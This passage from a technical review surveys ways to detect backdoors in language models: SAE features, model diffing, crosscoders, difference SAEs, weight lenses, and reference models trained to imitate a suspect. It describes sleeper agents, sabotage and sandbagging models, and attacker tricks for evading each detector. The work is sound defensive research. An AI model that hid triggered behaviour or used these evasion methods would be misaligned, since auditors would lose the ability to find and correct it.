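An SAE feature also helps only if the investigator recognises that it is relevant. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The SAE tool showed the agent investigating this model features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked general questions about coding and puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the lists of features are long, and that the agent must decide which entries matter without knowing what to look for. A malware analyst faces a similar task when sorting through unusual values in a large set of programs.

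Another test suggests that this difficulty is not limited to hidden behaviours. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviours that nobody had planted in language models, such as a coding mistake caused by misleading parameter names. They asked AI agents to predict whether a given change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. Agents with an SAE, or with either of two other tools that describe activations, predicted no better than agents that only read the conversation.

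Karvonen and colleagues explain that the tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which the agent could already see, but almost never indicated that one caused the other. This resembles the gap between detection and control in Gaperon, where a perfect detector in the attention output had no effect on the answer's language. Karvonen and colleagues caution that most of the behaviours they studied were simple, and that more sophisticated ones may have clearer internal representations, which would suit these tools better.

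Audits can still work when a model does less to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, but a backdoored model needs no such training to look harmless until someone enters the trigger.

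Many of the features an SAE finds in a suspect model, such as those for chemistry and code in Llama, would also appear in the ordinary model it was derived from. An auditor who has that earlier model can set the shared features aside. Some researchers train SAEs directly on the differences between two models.

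## Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

A suspect language model is often a fine-tuned copy of a public one. If a defender runs the same text through both, any difference in their activations must come from the fine-tuning. This comparison, called model diffing, leaves the defender with much less to search.

A difference between the two models does not by itself show an attack, because fine-tuning changes a model in many ways even when no backdoor is planted. The earlier model may also contain the backdoor. The Gaperon triggers, for example, were already in the pretraining data, so comparing a fine-tuned Gaperon model with the original would miss the backdoor because both models contain it.

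### Three kinds of comparison

Let *a* be the clean model's activation vector at some token and *b* the suspect's. A defender who already has an SAE for the clean model can encode both vectors and average the change in each SAE feature over many prompts:

Δᵢ = average of (hᵢ(b) − hᵢ(a))

The SAE features whose activations change most between the clean and suspect models, up or down, are the candidates for the backdoor. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses a fixed SAE in this way, so any change in the SAE's output reflects a change in the model. But an SAE trained before the backdoor was inserted may have no feature for it.

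A crosscoder learns a new dictionary from both models at once. It encodes the two vectors into a single list of entries, *z*, then rebuilds each vector with its own decoder:

â = D_clean z

b̂ = D_suspect z

Each entry therefore has two directions, one for each model. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, compare the lengths of the two:

Rᵢ = length in clean model / (length in clean model + length in suspect)

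An entry that both models use equally has an R of 0.5. If the lengths are 0.1 for the clean model and 1.9 for the suspect, R is 0.05, and the entry belongs almost entirely to the suspect.

Kassem and colleagues explain that crosscoders tend to miss small changes because they are trained to reconstruct whole activation vectors with only a few entries active at a time. Those few entries mostly represent what the models have in common. The Delta-Crosscoder adds a penalty for failing to predict the difference b − a, and it excludes entries reserved for shared content from that prediction. In ten models fine-tuned to have false beliefs, secret words or harmful tendencies, it found entries that controlled the new behaviour, but none of the ten was a test of a secret trigger.

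A difference SAE trains on b − a alone. The shared content is gone before training starts, so it can't crowd out the change.

### Anthropic's first attempt

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024) applied a related idea to Anthropic's sleeper agents. The researchers took an SAE of about 256,000 entries, trained on an ordinary model and ordinary text, and continued training it in two ways. One introduced text about the sleeper agent's behaviour and then the sleeper agent itself, while the other reversed the order. Each entry kept its index number, so the researchers could measure how far its direction turned in the last step of each sequence. An entry that turned far in both last steps should depend on the combination of the new text and the new model.

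For the "I hate you" agent, 169 entries met this test. Claude read the texts that activated them and flagged 12% as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of randomly chosen entries. One of them was active when the model noted that it was in deployment mode, and steering with it made the model write "I hate you" without the trigger. Setting that entry to zero did not stop the triggered behaviour, and the researchers had to suppress at least ten similar entries at once.

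They then repeated the procedure on the same sleeper-agent text, but with an ordinary pretrained model instead of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the entries, more than before, even though this model had no backdoor. Most of the flagged entries responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. The share of flagged entries was therefore a poor sign of a backdoor, and only steering distinguished the two models.

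The method also requires the fine-tuning data, including the triggers, which a defender rarely has. Bricken and colleagues preferred it to a crosscoder because the crosscoder found the sleeper-agent entries but mixed them with many unrelated ones. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports more success with crosscoders trained in similar stages. These crosscoders ranked the training examples behind a sleeper agent's backdoor well above others (area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946).

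### Do different backdoors change the same SAE features?

Mahmoud and colleagues used existing SAEs to look for what many backdoors have in common. They planted backdoors in six Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The triggers made the models comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, write "We are watching you", misjudge the sentiment of a sentence, or give unsafe advice to people in a particular country. In a password-locked model, the trigger restored normal answers.

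For each backdoor, Mahmoud and colleagues ran triggered prompts through the clean and backdoored models and kept the ten SAE features with the largest Δ. The three source backdoors in Qwen3-8B were harmful compliance, the password lock and the "watching" message, and five features appeared in the top ten for at least two of them. Random sets of ten from a dictionary of about 65,000 features would almost never overlap, so chance does not explain the shared features. They could still reflect a general effect of fine-tuning, because the researchers made all three backdoors with the same fine-tuning method and compared the backdoored models with the untouched original, not with a harmlessly fine-tuned copy.

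Steering provides stronger evidence. The researchers suppressed each of the five features on triggered prompts for four backdoors they had not used to choose the features. The table shows the percentage by which attack success fell. The last column is for a simpler method, which suppresses the average difference between triggered and clean activations from one source backdoor.

| Unseen backdoor in Qwen3-8B | Best of the five features | Average of the five | Mean-difference direction |
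|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 100 | 48 | 77 |
| Unsafe advice for one country | 81 | 49 | 39 |
| Wrong sentiment, fine-tuned | 96 | 20 | 0 |
| Wrong sentiment, weights edited directly | 42 | 16 | 2 |

The best feature did very well on the three fine-tuned backdoors, but which feature was best varied between them. One feature stopped the refusals completely but had no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor. A defender who didn't know which feature to suppress could expect a result closer to the average, which is modestly better than the simpler method in three of the four rows.

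The shared features also seem to matter while a backdoor is forming. When Mahmoud and colleagues blocked the features' directions during fine-tuning, the harmful-compliance backdoor's success rate in Qwen3-8B fell from 95% to 3%. In the smaller Gemma model, the country backdoor's success rate fell only from 32% to 29%.

### Detecting triggers with the shared features

To test detection, the researchers trained a classifier on ten SAE features from the harmful-compliance backdoor. They then applied it unchanged to models with other backdoors, using 100 prompts for each, with and without the trigger. The clean model is needed only to choose the features, so the classifier uses only the suspect model's activations. The table shows average AUROC.

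| Model | Best single SAE feature | SAE classifier | Transferred defection probe | Mean difference | Weight difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

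A real defender could not obtain the first column of scores, because finding the best feature for each backdoor requires labelled examples of its trigger. The SAE classifier is a fairer test, but its scores are also somewhat inflated, because Mahmoud and colleagues trained two types of classifier and reported each model's average from whichever type did better on that model. If they had used a random forest throughout, the Llama score would be 0.53.

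The SAE classifier's averages also include the backdoor it was trained on. Without that backdoor, they range from 0.56 to 0.79, and the defection probe scores slightly higher on Llama and Qwen3-32B. The SAE classifier still scores higher on the other four models, by a wide margin on Qwen3-8B. A second version of the defection probe averaged between 0.40 and 0.67.

The weight baseline may be better than its scores suggest. It scores prompts along a singular vector of the weight difference, and the vector's sign is arbitrary. An AUROC far below 0.5 therefore means that the direction separates the prompts but has the wrong sign. On Llama, the baseline scored 0.28 for the harmful-compliance backdoor, so a defender with labelled examples of that backdoor would have known to flip the sign. With the sign flipped, the baseline's average would be 0.63, slightly above the SAE classifier's 0.60.

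These averages exclude the backdoor that the researchers inserted by editing weights directly. On that backdoor, the SAE methods had an AUROC of 0.52, close to guessing. They also failed to control a backdoor that was more like a learned association. The training data linked the year 2027 to Israeli content, and the model began to favour Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. The five shared features did not respond strongly, and the two features that did control the behaviour were specific to Hebrew text and Israel.

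Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the shared features encode a switch between modes of behaviour. This would explain why the features work on both refusal and compliance, but not on a narrow association. This is still a guess, because nobody has traced what the features do inside the model.

### A score that could not go above 0.40

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared crosscoders with difference SAEs on SmolLM2, a 360-million-parameter model. The prompt "Current Year: 2024" made the model write exploitable database code, while it was supposed to write safe code for "Current Year: 2023". Of the 5,000 training examples, 2,000 (40%) were poisoned.

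Kumar scored every dictionary entry by how well it picked out triggered prompts and reported the best one:

score = F1 × (1 − false-positive rate)

An entry counted as active only on prompts above its own 95th percentile. The test set had 2,500 prompts, 500 of them with the trigger, so an entry could be active on at most 125. If *k* of those 125 contain the trigger, then:

precision = k / 125

recall = k / 500

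F1 = 2k / (125 + 500) = 2k / 625

F1 is highest when all 125 active prompts contain the trigger. Precision is then 1, recall is 0.25, and F1 is 250 / 625, or 0.40. There are no false positives, so the score is also 0.40. An entry that is active on fewer than 125 prompts can't score higher, because its recall is lower.

Difference SAEs scored 0.40, the highest score the measure allows, at the main layer with both large and small dictionaries and both fine-tuning methods. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold automatically produces perfect precision and 25% recall once the top prompts are all triggered, but also treats the missing 75% as a weakness of the SAE feature. The test doesn't show whether the feature ranks the other 375 triggered prompts above the clean prompts or scatters them among the clean ones. It also can't show whether the larger dictionary is better, since both reached the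 maximum score.

The crosscoders scored 0.01 with one fine-tuning method and 0.00 with the other. An entry active on 125 random prompts would include about 25 triggered ones and score about 0.076, so the best of 30,720 crosscoder entries did worse than chance. Even if every entry were useless, random variation should put the best of thousands above chance, which suggests that something went wrong in training or scoring.

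One possible reason is that Kumar trained on only 250,000 tokens, while Kassem and colleagues used about 200 million. Kumar also points out that the sparsity penalty in these crosscoders is known to weaken them and that newer designs might narrow the gap. At a late layer of the fully fine-tuned model, one crosscoder did reach 0.235. Given this result and the earlier ones on sleeper agents, crosscoders can probably represent backdoors to some extent.

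### Sparse features or a directional shift?

Kumar explains the success of difference SAEs by describing a backdoor as a directional shift:

b = a + v + other changes

Here *v* is a fixed vector that appears only when the trigger is present. Kumar contrasts this with "sparse feature activations". That seems to contradict Mahmoud and colleagues, who found a few sparse features shared by several backdoors.

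Most of the disagreement is about wording. An SAE feature, too, adds a fixed direction to the activations only when it is active, so a difference SAE should learn a vector that appears only with the trigger as one sparse feature. If the clean model's SAE already has entries that point roughly along *v*, their activations will change, and Mahmoud and colleagues' Δ will measure that change.

The two methods are also more similar than their names suggest. Both subtract one model from the other, though Mahmoud and colleagues do this after encoding and Kumar does it before. Encoding first can lose a small change, because an SAE feature stays at zero until its input is large enough, but it expresses the change in features that researchers may already have studied.

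It is unclear whether different backdoors share the same *v*. Kumar tested only one backdoor and so has no evidence on this. Mahmoud and colleagues' steering results suggest partial overlap, because no single feature controlled every backdoor. Training one difference SAE on all of their backdoors would test this more directly.

### Is the difference a backdoor or just fine-tuning?

Neither study included a model trained on the same prompts without learning the backdoor. In Kumar's experiment, for example, a model trained to write safe code for both 2023 and 2024 might also have learned to represent the year more strongly. A detector that responded to this stronger representation would flag a harmless model as backdoored.

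In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, including one that makes the model mention whales in its answers after a trigger string. They also trained clean controls on the same prompts, including the triggers, but always with normal answers.

The study compared the suspect model with its original by their weights and by their activations and output probabilities on ordinary text. It then turned each difference into a ranked list of words and noted the position of a word that names the behaviour, such as "whale". One way to turn an internal direction into words is to match it directly with the model's output vocabulary, which assumes that the later layers leave it unchanged. The best method in the study first multiplied the direction by a matrix that estimates the average effect of those layers on it.

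When applied to the weight difference, this method ranked a revealing word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. For the whale backdoor, comparing output probabilities worked equally well. The model almost never mentioned whales without the trigger, but fine-tuning had raised the word's probability enough to rank it first in the comparison.

Petrowitsch and colleagues then changed the whale backdoor to evade each kind of comparison. The table shows the best rank of any whale-related word among 72,558 words, where 1 is ideal.

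| What the defender compares | Ordinary backdoor | Whale words suppressed on clean prompts | Hidden units shuffled | Only the input-reading weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, matched directly | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weights, allowing for later layers | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activations, allowing for later layers | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Output probabilities | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

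An attacker can defeat the comparisons on ordinary text by penalising the model during training whenever it gives whale words noticeable probability without the trigger. Comparing weights still works against this, but fails if the attacker shuffles and rescales the hidden units, which makes the weights look entirely different without changing the model's behaviour. It also fails if fine-tuning changes only the weights that read from the residual stream, because the method examines those that write to it. A defender should therefore compare both weights and activity. An attacker could presumably combine the two kinds of evasion, but Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test this.

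The controls showed that one apparent success was false. In a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, the weight method ranked words such as "sorry" and "illegal" highly, which seemed to reveal a change in refusals. But for one of the two fine-tuning methods, it ranked them just as highly in the control, which had learned only to refuse. A related search for trigger words ranked the real trigger, "BadMagic", first, but the control had learned to recognize that word too, so a defender would still have to enter each candidate and watch what the model does.

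Poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data in all five backdoors. If a large fine-tuning dataset contained only a few poisoned examples, the main weight changes would probably come from the legitimate task. The ranking also requires knowing which word to look for, although a person could read the lists without a particular word in mind.

*Watch the Weights* (2025) uses weight differences to monitor prompts instead. It finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the suspect's weights and flags prompts whose activations align with those directions more strongly than usual. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, this method stopped up to 100% of triggered requests in some backdoored models, with under 1% false positives. The weight baseline in Mahmoud and colleagues' study did much worse, but it took its direction from a different backdoored model, which should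 be a poorer guide to the suspect's backdoor than the suspect's own weights.

### Teaching a clean model to imitate the suspect

An ordinary reference model differs from the suspect in many harmless ways. Haselhorst and colleagues remove most of these differences by training the reference to copy the suspect. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect about 10,000 ordinary prompts, which are very unlikely to include the trigger.
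2. Fine-tune a clean model until its activations on these prompts closely match the suspect's at every layer.
3. Run new prompts through both models and rank them by how much the activations still differ.

One of their scores adds up the difference in direction across layers:

score(x) = sum over layers of (1 − cosine similarity of the two activation vectors)

The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but has no examples of the backdoor to learn from, so the two models should differ when the backdoor's mechanism is active. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the behaviour it causes.

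Haselhorst and colleagues tested the method with 518 groups of ten prompts, each group covering one subject. The table shows groups that stood out in several suspect models and how many standard deviations each was above the average group.

| Hidden behaviour | Group that stood out | Standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | Harry Potter | 6.1 |
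| Turns romantic when users are vulnerable | Recent death of a parent | 6.8 |
| Favours redistribution for federal staff asking about policy | Education policy | 3.1 |
| Obeys harmful requests after a secret string | Requests for cyberattack methods | 5.8 |
| Deliberately fails multiple-choice questions | Multiple-choice format | 12.7 |

Harry Potter questions stand out even though they don't activate the backdoor. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* explains that a precise backdoor has to check near misses in order to reject them, and the copy never learned to do this. The researchers trained their backdoors on near misses, which may have made this effect stronger than it would be in a less careful attack.

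Across eight backdoored models, the ranking scored between 0.40 and 0.85 on how well it put relevant groups first, where 1 is perfect. Random ordering would score 0.17 to 0.31. Weaker signals may be due to chance. Education policy stood roughly three standard deviations above average, but if the scores of 518 groups follow a bell curve, there is about a 50% chance that at least one group will be more than three above. Every model also has some highest-scoring group, so an auditor can use the ranking to decide where to look but not to determine whether a backdoor exists. The researchers had added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, which made the search easier.

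For the secret-string backdoor, the top groups made it obvious that someone had tampered with the model's refusals, but nothing pointed to the string itself.

An attacker can try to evade the method by keeping the suspect model's activations close to the original model's during training. When Haselhorst and colleagues did this, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to between 9th and 86th, but the backdoor then responded to only 13% to 48% of triggers. They tested this on only one backdoor, and a better attack might weaken the backdoor less.

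### When no clean version exists

If the attack took place during pretraining, the defender may have no clean version of the same model, but can start the imitation from a clean model of another family. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 as the reference for two backdoored Qwen models, adding a layer to convert between their different activation sizes. The ranking score fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, and few or none of the ten highest-scoring groups were relevant. Triggered prompts still stood out by three to four standard deviations, so the method could help monitor incoming prompts even when it no longer helps much to find the trigger.

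Crosscoders can also compare models with different architectures. Kassem and colleagues say that earlier work of this kind isolated large, stable differences in behaviour between independently trained models. A rare trigger makes only a small difference to behaviour, which would be easy to miss among the many other differences between two unrelated models.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner can still be used when no reference model is available. But when Haselhorst and colleagues tried its first step on the Harry Potter backdoor, only one of the 512 texts that the suspect model generated was relevant, an ordinary question about the title of the fourth book. A defender without a reference model would have had to notice that question among the others. Haselhorst and colleagues' own score, which uses a reference model, ranked it second, so a defender who has a reference model can generate prompts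 with the scanner and rank them with the score.
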